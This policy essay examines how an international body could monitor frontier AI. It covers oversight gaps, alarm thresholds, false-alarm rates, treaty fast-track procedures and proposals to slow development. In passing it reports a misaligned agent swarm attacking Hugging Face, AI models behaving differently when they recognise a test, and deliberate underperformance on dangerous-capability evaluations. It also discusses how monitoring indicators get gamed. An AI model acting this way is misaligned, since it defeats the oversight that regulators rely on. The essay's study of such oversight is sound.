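| Tested control | Empty. No rule requires anyone to measure how much bad work gets past the company's checks | Partial. Companies test models before release, and outsiders repeat some of the tests |

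The last row is the easiest to fill in wrongly. A company's policy may require people to review all important code, but that review isn't a tested control until somebody has planted flaws and counted how many the reviewers found. Even then, the result may be too optimistic. Tiedrich, in the OECD's *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, cites an international expert panel's finding that AI evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance, for instance because the test environment is too different from real-world conditions.

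To rank the rows, the body needs to know how much of each activity there is and how quickly it is growing. Suppose one poorly covered activity amounts to 100 units of work and doubles every two years, while another amounts to 20 units and doubles every four months. After a year, the first has reached 141 units and the second 160, so ranking them by their size at the start would have put them in the wrong order.

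Research agents are in the fast-growing group. At OpenAI, their running time relative to human work at least tripled between the start of June and mid-August 2026. The number of frontier models on the European market doesn't grow nearly that fast. Internal research agents would therefore go near the top of the list, and the first gap to fix would be the lack of a test of the company's checks.

Hours are only a rough guide to demand, which also depends on error rates and stakes. The body should adjust the ranking when it has data on defects or on the decisions that depend on the agents' work, but it shouldn't wait for perfect data before making a first list.

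### Looking outside the regulated area

A map of oversight can't reveal gaps in categories that nobody thought to include. Financial regulators learned this in 2008. They had watched banks closely, but much of the lending had moved to funds and investment vehicles that did similar business outside the same rules.

In 2010 the G20 countries asked the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, to strengthen oversight of this sector. The FSB has surveyed the sector every year since 2011. Like most proposed AI bodies, it can't compel companies or its own members to do anything. Its members include both the United States and China.

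In the survey's first stage, national authorities count the assets of all financial institutions that aren't banks, whether or not they look risky. In the second, they pick out the institutions that create risks like a bank's, such as funds that let investors withdraw money at once but hold assets that take weeks to sell. They classify institutions by what they do rather than by legal form, so a fund in one country and a trust in another fall into the same category if they do the same thing.

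This approach identified at least one serious weakness in time. In January 2020, the FSB reported that funds vulnerable to sudden withdrawals held more than 70% of the assets in the riskier group. Two months later, as the pandemic spread, investors rushed to withdraw money from such funds, and central banks had to step in to calm the markets. The FSB had found the weakness, but governments had not done enough about it.

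Yearly totals for each type of institution gave no warning of Archegos, a private firm that managed one investor's fortune. Archegos made very large bets on a few companies' shares through contracts with several banks. Each bank could see its own contracts but not the total. When the firm collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost more than $10 billion. The yearly totals could not have shown how much a single firm had borrowed.

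The survey is also slow. The FSB published its end-2023 figures in December 2024. The delay had little effect on the estimate of the sector's size, because non-bank assets grew by only about 8% in 2023. But a year-old figure for something that doubles every four months would be too low by a factor of eight.

A monitoring body for AI could copy the two stages but would have to run them far more often. It could start from all the AI chips in operation rather than from the companies that existing laws cover. More than half of the world's AI compute is outside the five leading American developers. The body would ask how this compute was being used, then look more closely at any organisation that trained large models or ran many agents without human approval, even if it didn't call itself an AI developer. It would also need to add up what each customer rents from different cloud companies, to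 avoid an AI version of Archegos.

### The assessment of 24 countries

Qiao and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to check national oversight in this way, for the World Internet Conference in November 2026. They assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using 22 indicators in six areas. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, including the United States, and eight are upper-middle-income, including China. The other three are Egypt, Ethiopia and India.

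The indicators are based on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. The researchers answered them using laws, official announcements and other public information up to 31 August 2026. They then placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest).

The tiers depend on particular combinations of answers, not on a points total. To reach tier A on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a formal duty to report, and a published record that an authority has dealt with a specific incident since 2024. Qiao and colleagues describe countries in tiers S and A as having "relatively stable arrangements". The table shows the share of countries that reached this standard on some indicators.

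| Area | Stronger results | Weaker results |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | Setting and updating standards: about two-thirds | Laws and policies: more than half |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Safety research: nearly half | Control over deployment: about one-fifth |
| Verification and compliance | Independent verification: more than 40% | Reporting of incidents and near misses: about one-quarter |
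| Monitoring and response | Identifying signs of risk: about two-thirds | Responding to incidents: about 40% |
| Accountability | Permissions and responsibility for AI agents: about one-third | Dividing responsibility between developers, users and others: about one-quarter |
| Cooperation and capacity building | Taking part in international bodies: more than half | Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders: fewer than 30% |

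One-quarter of the countries, or about six, have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, while about two-thirds have stable arrangements for identifying signs of risk. Many governments seem to have assigned someone to watch for AI risks without making sure that companies would report what went wrong.

Even one-quarter may be too high for near misses. Under the published criteria, a country can reach tier A without requiring anyone to report a near miss. It can also reach tier S without such a requirement if officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases. The number of countries where the law would have required someone to report OpenAI's May events to the government could be much smaller than six.

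The result on deployment helps find controls that nobody uses. To reach tier A, a country must have both the power to suspend or withdraw an AI system and a record of having suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. However, a country also misses tier A if its officials have not yet had a reason to act against a system.

#### How much weight the assessment can bear

The researchers relied on public evidence, so a "no" means only that they found no evidence. The campaign group ARI has described how American officials have held back frontier models without publishing their criteria. Researchers would struggle to find that kind of control in official documents. As a result, a country that publishes a lot will look better prepared than one that takes the same measures without publicising them.

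The percentages also give every country equal weight, although a monitoring body would care much more about the United States and China than about countries with no frontier developer. EU law counts towards the results for France, Germany and Italy, so one European rule can improve the scores of three countries.

Institutional ties are another reason to treat the report with care. The World Internet Conference is based in Beijing, and everyone in the writing group works for it or for another Chinese institution. China is one of the countries assessed, and the contributors include companies that any stricter rules would affect, such as the model developer MiniMax. Some contributors were foreign, and one of the three leaders is at Cambridge. The report says its conclusions don't represent the position of any institution or country.

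None of this proves that the results are biased. The questions and tier criteria are published, so a team from other countries could repeat the work and see where its answers differ. A monitoring body should arrange for that before using the results to put pressure on any government. The results also omit all military uses of AI.

### Indexes and maps of the rules

Another way to compare countries is to combine many indicators into an index. The OECD (2026) launched its OECD.AI Index in February to track how well governments follow its recommendations on AI. The index combines 28 AI-specific indicators into five components, one for each of the recommendations to policymakers.

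The OECD index is less useful for finding oversight gaps than the assessment of 24 countries. It measures support for innovation and the spread of AI as well as trustworthiness, so a country could improve its result without checking any frontier model more closely. It covers only OECD members, which leaves out China. A monitoring body would need to compare one year with the next, but the OECD, which updates the index annually, advises care in doing so because the indicators and data may change. The OECD designed the index to help governments find their relative strengths and weaknesses, and says it isn't a ranking.

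A country's ranking can depend heavily on which index is used. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indexes of AI readiness and governance that predate the OECD's new one. The average correlation between them was only 0.33, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. Estonia came 5th in the International Monetary Fund's index and 32nd in one by Tortoise Media. China came second in two indexes that emphasise research and industry, but much lower in two that emphasise government and institutions. Scores differed even where the indexes measured similar things. The average correlation between their measures of innovation and research was 0.58.

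A government could therefore usually find an index that made it look well prepared. A single score would also hide the information a monitoring body most needed, because two countries could have the same total when one lacked a law and the other had a good law that nobody enforced.

Maps of the rules themselves avoid this problem. *Decoding AI Governance*, published by the nonprofit Partnership on AI with Microsoft, introduces three tools. The "stack" arranges rules and agreements by how detailed they are, from broad declarations through legislation to technical standards. The "map" plots them against subjects such as transparency, so a reader can see, for example, a subject with plenty of laws but few technical standards. "Anchors and hooks" shows how one document builds on another, which helps people fill a gap by extending an existing document.

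The tools are good at showing where rules are missing, but they don't show whether an authority has the staff, data or tested controls to apply a rule. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* describes an event where some people discussing the tools also pointed out that an institution may not do in practice what its founders intended, and that its role can change. For instance, a safety institute might begin by looking for future risks and later move towards enforcement.

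Participants most often asked for the tools to be updated live, because the situation can change within a week. They also wanted common terms that distinguish near misses from failures, and a record of which measures are reducing risk. Brookings points to existing resources that could help, including an OECD database of policies in more than 80 countries.

The monitoring body could take its list of rules from such a database and focus on filling in the other columns. It might get some answers directly from governments. The OECD's *Pilot for the AI Policy Toolkit* includes a short questionnaire for mapping a country's AI policies. The OECD designed it partly because existing diagnostic tools are often too general to guide implementation or take too much work to complete. In a questionnaire about oversight, the monitoring body could ask for evidence with each answer, such as the date an authority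 last used a power.

### How early an alarm must sound

An alarm is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. Whether it does depends on how fast the measure is growing and how long governments take to respond.

Suppose a measure doubles every D months, and L months pass between the event that sets off the alarm and the action that reduces the danger. In L months the measure doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). For it to reach the danger level only when the action takes effect, the alarm has to be lower than the danger level by the same factor:

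alarm level = danger level × 2^(−L/D)

If the measure doubles every 4 months and governments take 12 months to act after an alarm, it will double three times before they act, so the alarm must be set at one-eighth of the danger level. If governments cut the delay to 4 months, the alarm can be set at one-half of that level.

| Delay before action takes effect | Alarm level if the measure doubles every 4 months | Alarm level if it doubles every 8 months |
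|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% of the danger level | 71% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 35% |
| 24 months | 1.6% | 12.5% |

METR's latest estimate is that the task-completion time horizon doubles about every four months. Suppose governments decided that a model would be dangerous once it could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 160 hours. At that rate, they would have to raise the alarm at 20 hours if there were a 12-month delay, but could wait until 80 hours if the delay were 4 months.

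A delay could reach 12 months if the body learned about a new model from a quarterly report four months after the developer's staff began using it, took a month to check the figures and another to convene governments, and then waited six months for them to bring in a new requirement. Notifying the body within days of internal use would remove most of the first four months. Governments could save much of the last six by agreeing in advance on what to do, though that depends more on law than on measurement.

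The bottom row shows why an ordinary law can't be the response to an alarm. If a new law takes two years, the alarm in this example has to sound when models can complete hacking tasks that take two and a half hours. A minister would struggle to persuade a parliament that such a model was an urgent threat.

#### Errors and sudden jumps

Measurement errors also change the lead time. METR's published time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if its estimates of how long tasks take humans are consistently wrong. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the published one and doubles every four months, governments lose nearly five months of warning. A warning planned for four months before a danger would then come after it.

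The doubling time may also change. If the alarm is set at one-eighth of the danger level and the measure starts to double every three months rather than every four, the warning time shrinks from 12 months to 9. If growth slows to a doubling every six months, the warning time lengthens to 18 months, and governments may act earlier than they need to.

Progress may also jump instead of following the curve, because companies release models at intervals and each can be much better than the last. Suppose a measure stands at 45% of the danger level, just below an alarm set at 50%. If the next model arrives six months later and the measure doubles every four months on average, it jumps to 127%, passing the alarm and the danger level at once without any advance warning.

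To allow for this, a monitoring body could lower its alarm threshold by the size of a typical jump, here from 50% to about 18%. It could also ask for tests during training, which would reveal part of the rise before the model was finished. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several leading indicators in real time, with systems that can detect sudden changes rather than only extend a trend.

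The formula works only for measures that grow by doubling. The share of AI-written code that people review, for example, is always between zero and 100%. If it is falling by 8 percentage points a month and action takes four months, it will drop 32 points before the action is complete. If governments won't accept less than 25%, the body should raise the alarm at 57%.

### How many alarms would be real

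An early alarm is more likely to be false because it rests on weaker evidence. Alarms are also more likely to be false when real gaps are rare, and people tend to underestimate this effect.

Suppose a monitoring body reviews 1,000 activities at AI companies, and 20 of them have a serious oversight gap. If the reviews detect 80% of the real gaps and wrongly raise an alarm in 10% of the other cases, they will produce 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only about 14% of the alarms will be real.

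If every alarm led to an emergency meeting of governments, six out of seven meetings would be over false alarms. Suppose the body instead checks each alarm a second time with a different, equally accurate method.

| | Real gaps | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| After a second, independent check | about 13 | about 10 | 57% |

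The second check removes about nine-tenths of the false alarms, but it also removes three of the 16 real gaps that the first check found. Since the first check missed four, the body would find 13 of the 20 real gaps.

These figures assume that the two checks go wrong for different reasons. If both rely on the same faulty data from a company, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. Suppose half of the 98 false alarms have a shared cause like this. The second check would confirm those 49 and about five of the other 49, so only 19% of the confirmed alarms would be real.

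A second check should use different evidence from the first, and preferably different people. If a company's logs suggest an undeclared training run, the body could look at electricity use or the cloud provider's records. If a staff survey suggests that engineers no longer review agents' work, an embedded evaluator could examine a sample of the code. This is a practical reason to follow Sarma and colleagues' advice that combining several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure.

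The body can also use the map to focus its reviews on activities with empty cells. Perhaps 20 in every 100 activities it reviews will then have a serious gap, instead of 2. The first check alone would produce 16 correct alarms and 8 false ones for every 100 reviews, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.

How much certainty the body needs depends on what it will do next. After a first alarm, it could ask the company for an explanation, which would do little harm even if the alarm were false. It should have independent confirmation before it convenes governments. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, it might reasonably accept more false alarms to miss fewer real ones.

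### When companies are judged by an indicator

Once a government rewards or punishes companies according to an indicator of what they do, those companies have a reason to change the number, and improving what it measures may not be the easiest way to do so. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975.

Countries already respond to AI indexes in this way. Levy Yeyati calls it investing for the index, and warns that governments may spend scarce money on glossy strategies, patents or showcase institutions because these raise their scores. Governments could do the same with oversight, for example by opening an incident-reporting office with only two employees to fill a cell in the map.

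Suppose a regulator requires a company to have people review 75% of AI-written code changes instead of 25%, and the company complies without hiring anyone. Reviewers now have a third as much time for each change. If careful review had cut the defect rate in reviewed changes from 5% to 1%, hurried review might cut it only to 3%. The indicator, the share of changes reviewed, would triple, but the overall defect rate would fall only from 4% to 3.5%, instead of to 2% with careful review.

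A second measure often reveals the trick, because it is harder to improve two numbers dishonestly than one.

| Indicator | How a company could improve it cheaply | What could reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code changes reviewed | Approve changes without reading them | Time spent on each review, and defects in reviewed code |
| Number of incidents | Search fewer logs | Number of logs searched, and incidents that outsiders find |
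| Score on a dangerous-capability test | Use a weak scaffold or a low effort setting | A repeat of the test by an outside evaluator |
| Share of compute used for capabilities research | Relabel some of the projects | An audit of randomly chosen projects |
| Training compute | Train a small model on a larger one's outputs | A capability test of the small model |

Test scores can be distorted upward or downward. A company wants high scores on the general benchmarks that customers read, so it may train its models to do well on them. But it has an incentive to get a low score on a dangerous-capability test if a high one would delay a release. If a model improved at everything except hacking, a monitoring body would have good reason to repeat the hacking tests.

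An AI company could also make its count of agents look smaller by pausing some of them on the day it counts. The bank Lehman Brothers did something similar in 2008, when it moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet for a few days around the end of a quarter so that its published accounts showed less debt. The body can prevent AI companies from doing this by asking for totals or averages over the whole quarter, and by checking the logs for a few days that it picks afterwards.

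Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the higher emissions in normal driving by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. An AI model can recognise a test by itself, so it may behave differently during one even if its developer planned no deception. Records of how the model behaves in real use are the closest equivalent to the road measurements.

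Changing the tests regularly also helps. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. They recommend tests with new questions every month, and question sets that evaluators keep under strict access controls. New questions make results from different months harder to compare, so the body would need to keep some questions the same and make sure companies never saw them.

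Some figures, such as the number of near misses, should never become targets, because a company can reach zero by not looking for any. A regulator should penalise a company for failing to look for near misses or report them, but not for how many it finds.

Triggers are harder to protect because governments have to agree in advance on the level at which they will act, and companies will find out what it is. Some will probably try to stay just below it, as taxpayers do with income thresholds. A monitoring body could publish the trigger but keep secret which logs, projects and test questions it would examine next. It should look most closely at companies whose figures are just below the trigger.

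## Acting faster than legislation

A trigger does little good if it only starts a debate about a new law. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet by infecting other people's computers. This is one executive's guess, but few legislatures could pass a law in that time even if they agreed with him.

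### Where the time goes

Several steps separate a warning from a binding rule, and governments can complete some of them before any warning. The durations below are illustrative.

| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The monitoring body learns of a new model | 4 months | 5 days | A duty to report internal use promptly |
| Evaluators confirm what the model can do | 1 month | 3 weeks | Appointed evaluators and unused test tasks |
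| Governments decide whether to act | 1 month | 3 days | A trigger, and somebody to certify it |
| Officials write the measure | 3 months | None | An agreed text |
| The measure becomes law in the host state | 12 months | None | A law that already grants the power |
| Companies comply | 3 months | 2 weeks | A practised way to restrict a model |

The delay falls from 24 months to 43 days. In the earlier example, the danger level was hacking tasks that take a person 160 hours. With the shorter delay, the alarm could be set at tasks that take about 125 hours instead of two and a half.

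Twelve months is an optimistic estimate for passing a law. The EU took more than five years to get from a proposal to enforceable rules for general-purpose models. A law may also need further work after it passes. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the US Congress required companies to report serious cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents must be reported.

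Some of the delay will always remain, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

### Four treaties with fast procedures

A treaty normally binds a state only once the state has ratified it, often after a vote in parliament. Some treaties let their members make technical changes without ratification. The international rules on disease outbreaks set deadlines, measured in hours, for passing on a warning.

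| Treaty | How the procedure works | Legal timetable | Can one state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Convention (aviation) | A standard takes effect unless a majority of states disapproves | Three months to disapprove, or longer if the Council allows it | Yes, by declaring a difference |
| Safety of Life at Sea (shipping) | A change takes effect unless more than a third of states, or states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object | Two years to object, or as little as one, and then six months | Yes, by objecting |
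| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | The parties adjust limits by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds vote with separate majorities of developed and developing countries | Six months' notice of a proposal, and six months before it takes effect | No, short of leaving the treaty |
| International Health Regulations | States must report outbreaks, and the WHO may follow up unofficial reports | 48 hours to assess, 24 to notify, 24 to answer a query | Not from a single alert, but states can reject amendments |

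#### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, has a Council of 36 states that adopts standards for all 193 members. A 2006 ICAO resolution set 17 July as the date an amendment would take effect unless a majority disapproved, and 23 November as the date from which states had to apply it. *ICAO Amendment Process*, a guide, reports that a majority has never disapproved and that the usual gap between adoption and application is eight months.

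However, most of the work comes before adoption. ICAO estimates that a proposal typically takes about two years to become a standard, so the whole process lasts about two years and eight months. Treating silence as consent shortens only the stage after adoption.

The Council can move much faster when experts have already studied the problem. On 27 January 2016 its technical commission recommended a ban on shipping lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, according to National Law Review's *International Civil Aviation Organization Bans Bulk Shipments of Lithium Batteries as Cargo* (2016). The Council adopted the ban on 22 February, and ICAO (2016) announced that it would take effect on 1 April, 65 days after the recommendation. But American officials had been burning containers of 5,000 batteries in tests almost two years earlier. *UN panel agrees to ban battery shipments on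 airliners* (Lowy, 2016) also notes that the decision wasn't binding, though most countries follow the agency's standards.

The rules on power banks took longer. ICAO's *Information Related to Addendum No. 1 to the 2025-2026 Edition* attributes the rules to a growing number of cabin fires and an accident in January 2025. Experts recommended changes that October, and the new limits took effect on 27 March 2026, the day ICAO issued them, according to The Compliance Center's *New ICAO Power Bank Addendum Now in Effect* (2026). About nine of the 14 months between the accident and the rules passed before anyone made a formal recommendation.

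A state that won't apply a new International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) standard must tell ICAO within 60 days of the standard's adoption. According to the training company Sassofia (2026), other countries don't have to recognise a state's certificates and licences if its rules are weaker than the standard. Unreported differences are a bigger problem, because pilots and airlines can't tell which rules a country applies. An ICAO manual summarised by GlobalSpec found that more than 70% of states had no effective system for identifying and reporting differences.

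An AI treaty could penalize opting out in a similar way. For example, members could refuse to accept safety tests carried out in a country that had rejected the testing standard.

#### Shipping

The 1960 version of the treaty on safety at sea (SOLAS) required two-thirds of its members to accept each amendment. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none gained enough acceptances to enter into force. The 1974 version introduced tacit acceptance, under which a technical change binds every member that doesn't object by a deadline. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO.

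After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used the procedure to impose security rules on ships and ports. They adopted the rules in December 2002 and brought them into effect in July 2004, close to the legal minimum of 18 months. Routine changes can take much longer. A list published by i-law shows that amendments adopted in May 2016 took effect only in January 2020, because the agency had begun to group most changes into four-year cycles to give the industry more stability.

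Even 18 months is a long time for AI, because a measure that doubles every four months would grow about 23-fold. The rule for blocking changes would also need careful design. If an AI treaty weighted objections by computing power, as SOLAS does by tonnage, the United States, with about 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022, could block any change by itself.

#### The ozone layer

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers without each country having to ratify the change. In September 2007 they brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a family of refrigerants, by ten years. By May 2008 the new schedule was binding on all parties, including any that preferred the old one. In practice, the parties have made all such adjustments by consensus.

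Adding a new chemical still requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments first proposed adding HFCs, another family of refrigerants, in 2009. They agreed in 2016, the amendment took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022.

An AI treaty could use the same division, with a quick procedure for changing numbers and a slow one for adding subjects. But the Montreal timetable takes at least a year from proposal to effect. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds a year, a new compute threshold would be three times too high on the day it took effect. The parties would do better to adopt a formula, such as an automatic yearly reduction, and use adjustments to correct the formula.

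Even when a rule binds every country, some producers may not comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, which countries had agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The treaty's reporting system had missed the new production because illegal producers don't report their output.

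#### Disease outbreaks

The current health regulations were adopted in 2005, after China took about three months to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about SARS. States must now notify the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The WHO can also act on press reports or other unofficial sources. It asks the state to verify them, and may share what it knows with other governments if the state refuses to cooperate and the risk is serious enough.

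The rules only partly worked during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. They asked China for information the next day, and Chinese officials provided it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. On 22 and 23 January the WHO's advisory committee split over whether to declare an emergency, which the director-general did on 30 January. Many governments then waited to see what would happen, and an independent panel later called February 2020 a lost month.

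Countries can also suffer for reporting quickly. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly announced the Omicron variant, and many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, against the WHO's advice. An AI monitoring body would have the same problem if only the first company to report a new danger faced restrictions.

The power to use unofficial reports would have been useful in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. A monitoring body could have asked every host state that day to check with its developers. With a 24-hour deadline, OpenAI would have had to start looking by 17 July, three days before it learned of its connection to the attack. The attack was already over, but the same agents might have been attacking others.

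### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger lets governments decide before a crisis, rather than during one, how to respond if a model reaches a set level. Governments should set that level, because it depends on how much danger they are willing to accept, but experts should certify that a model has reached it, because that is a question of measurement. If the company or its host state could veto the certificate, either could block the response when it was most needed.

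At the WHO, the director-general makes the final decision on whether to declare an international health emergency. In July 2022, he declared one for mpox although more members of the advisory committee opposed the declaration than supported it. This arrangement avoids deadlock but places a lot of trust in one official. A small panel deciding by majority would take a few days longer but be harder to pressure.

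The law must also already permit the action. No international body can order a company in California to restrict a model, so the host state's law would have to require that state's regulator to act on the certificate.

In the hacking example, a delay of 43 days would allow a trigger at 125 hours. But published time horizons could be too low by a factor of 2.3, so governments divide 125 by 2.3, which gives about 54, and round down to 50 hours.

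| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A company's staff begin using a new model |
| 5 | The company notifies the host state and the monitoring body |
| 26 | Two evaluators finish testing at maximum effort. One estimates a horizon of 45 hours, the other 70 |
| 29 | The panel takes the geometric mean, 56 hours, and certifies that the model has reached the trigger |
| 43 | The company has put the agreed restrictions in place |
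| 133 | The restrictions end unless governments renew them |

The restrictions might bar the company from publishing the weights, allow only vetted defenders to use the model's hacking abilities, and require human approval before its agents act on outside systems. Meanwhile, the host state would warn hospitals and power companies to strengthen their defences.

Without a rule for combining results, the company would cite the 45-hour result and its critics would cite the 70-hour one. The margin for error also matters. If the published figure were 2.3 times too low, the true horizon would be about 129 hours, which is still below the danger level.

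These restrictions are easy to reverse, so it is reasonable to impose them automatically based on one indicator. Stopping the company's training would cost far more and should require a vote. Governments would need to review the level perhaps twice a year, since better defences might make a 50-hour horizon less worrying.

### What happens when an evaluator misses a deadline

A deadline for evaluators prevents endless delay, but the law must specify what happens if they miss it. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for an American law would let a developer release its model if CAISI, the government's testing centre, missed the deadline.

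Khan, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that OpenAI's design reverses the usual logic of precaution, because a model is released when the regulator is too busy. A draft House bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI. Khan thinks money would be tightest for experts, whom companies pay far more, and for secure computing facilities. One alternative would be to give the evaluator a limited extension. Khan acknowledges that OpenAI's design has an advantage, since no single government office could stop a company from releasing a model to the public.

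Suppose an evaluator can test 10 models a quarter and developers submit 15. Under automatic release, five untested models go out every quarter. Under automatic refusal, 20 models are waiting after a year, and the last in the queue waits another six months. A 30-day extension gives the evaluator time to test about three more models, which would cover a small surge but not a permanent shortage of testing capacity.

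The default outcome when an evaluation is delayed also changes how developers and governments behave. Developers gain by submitting several models at once if the default is release. If it is refusal, a government can block models without deciding to, by underfunding the evaluator.

American drug law once had a rule like OpenAI's. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In 1960, thalidomide stayed off the market only because one reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects, and in 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's approval before a drug could be sold.

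For AI, a reasonable compromise would be one extension, followed by a limited release to selected customers while testing continued. The developer could earn some revenue, and the evaluator's lack of staff wouldn't automatically lead to the model's release to the general public.

Defaults can also get around a veto. Under a 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, UN sanctions would return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September although Russia and China objected. Either country could have vetoed new sanctions, but not the return of the old ones. Both refused to recognise the result, so some states may still ignore a rule set by default.

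### Current proposals to slow development

In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the company gave few specifics but pointed to agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The United States and the Soviet Union took six years, from 1981 to 1987, to negotiate the main treaty of that kind.

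OpenAI followed within about a week. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Of the proposals, this comes closest to giving an international body a role in a slowdown, but it leaves open who would decide when one was needed.

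In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Experts explain that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

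Amodei's November essay is more specific. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) lists what Amodei wants American law to include.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model, and the government could block its release, training or internal use.
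- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much more capable model could help to build its successors.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Parekh describes the last principle as a set of capability thresholds. A company could not train or deploy a model beyond a threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. The thresholds are in effect triggers, though they still need numerical values.

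The second principle would provide the legal power that the hacking example depends on. Congress would have to enact it, however, and Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

#### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He has said the company may lengthen its wait. During the wait, staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

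In the hacking example, the evaluators finish on day 26. A 14-day wait starting on day 0 would end before anyone outside the company had a result, but a 60-day wait would leave time to certify the trigger and impose restrictions.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) argues that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström imagines six more generations of Anthropic's models after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well. Only the longer wait comes close to that, and even that total overstates the gain, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait.

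Anthropic has also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Both steps are voluntary, and Amodei accepts that self-regulation isn't enough because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

The American proposals disagree about existing state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to replace state rules on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress removed those rules before CAISI was ready, neither the state nor the federal system would be working. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Under his version, state laws and company liability would still apply if the federal system started late.

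### The case against speed

Fast procedures take decisions away from parliaments. When ICAO's Council adopts a standard, officials from 36 states make a rule for 193, and a legislature that disagrees may not hear of it in time. That is easier to accept for battery shipments than for a technology that could change most people's work. Khan adds that a body which keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from those who know the most about the technology, which in AI means the companies.

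Karpf argues that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shouldn't set the pace of AI. Amodei proposed an industry-wide slowdown when Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell its shares. Karpf allows that his concern may be genuine, but a slowdown can also protect whichever company is ahead. OpenAI, also an AI developer, wrote in its blueprint that in principle no company should decide the pace and that the choice should be left to democratic processes.

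The Trump administration's unexplained restrictions on frontier models are an example of acting quickly without clear rules. Nolan reports that in the two months before the July letter, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The officials may have been right about the danger, but outsiders had no published standard for judging their decisions.

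Faster AI development also leaves less time to discover that a measurement is wrong. METR's estimates of how quickly Anthropic's models are improving range from below to above twice the earlier rate, so a trigger set at twice that rate could be far off or long past. Narayanan, a computer scientist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is close, argues that delegating tasks to AI doesn't necessarily automate the whole research process or speed it up. He still considers research that runs with no human involvement a better target for regulation than a compute threshold. This suggests basing the trigger on whether people still direct the research, which an embedded evaluator could observe, instead of on a disputed estimate of speed.

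A false alarm can make people less safe. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and according to Parekh, its models found many of them. If a hacking trigger kept such a model from defenders as well as attackers, security problems would go unfixed for longer.

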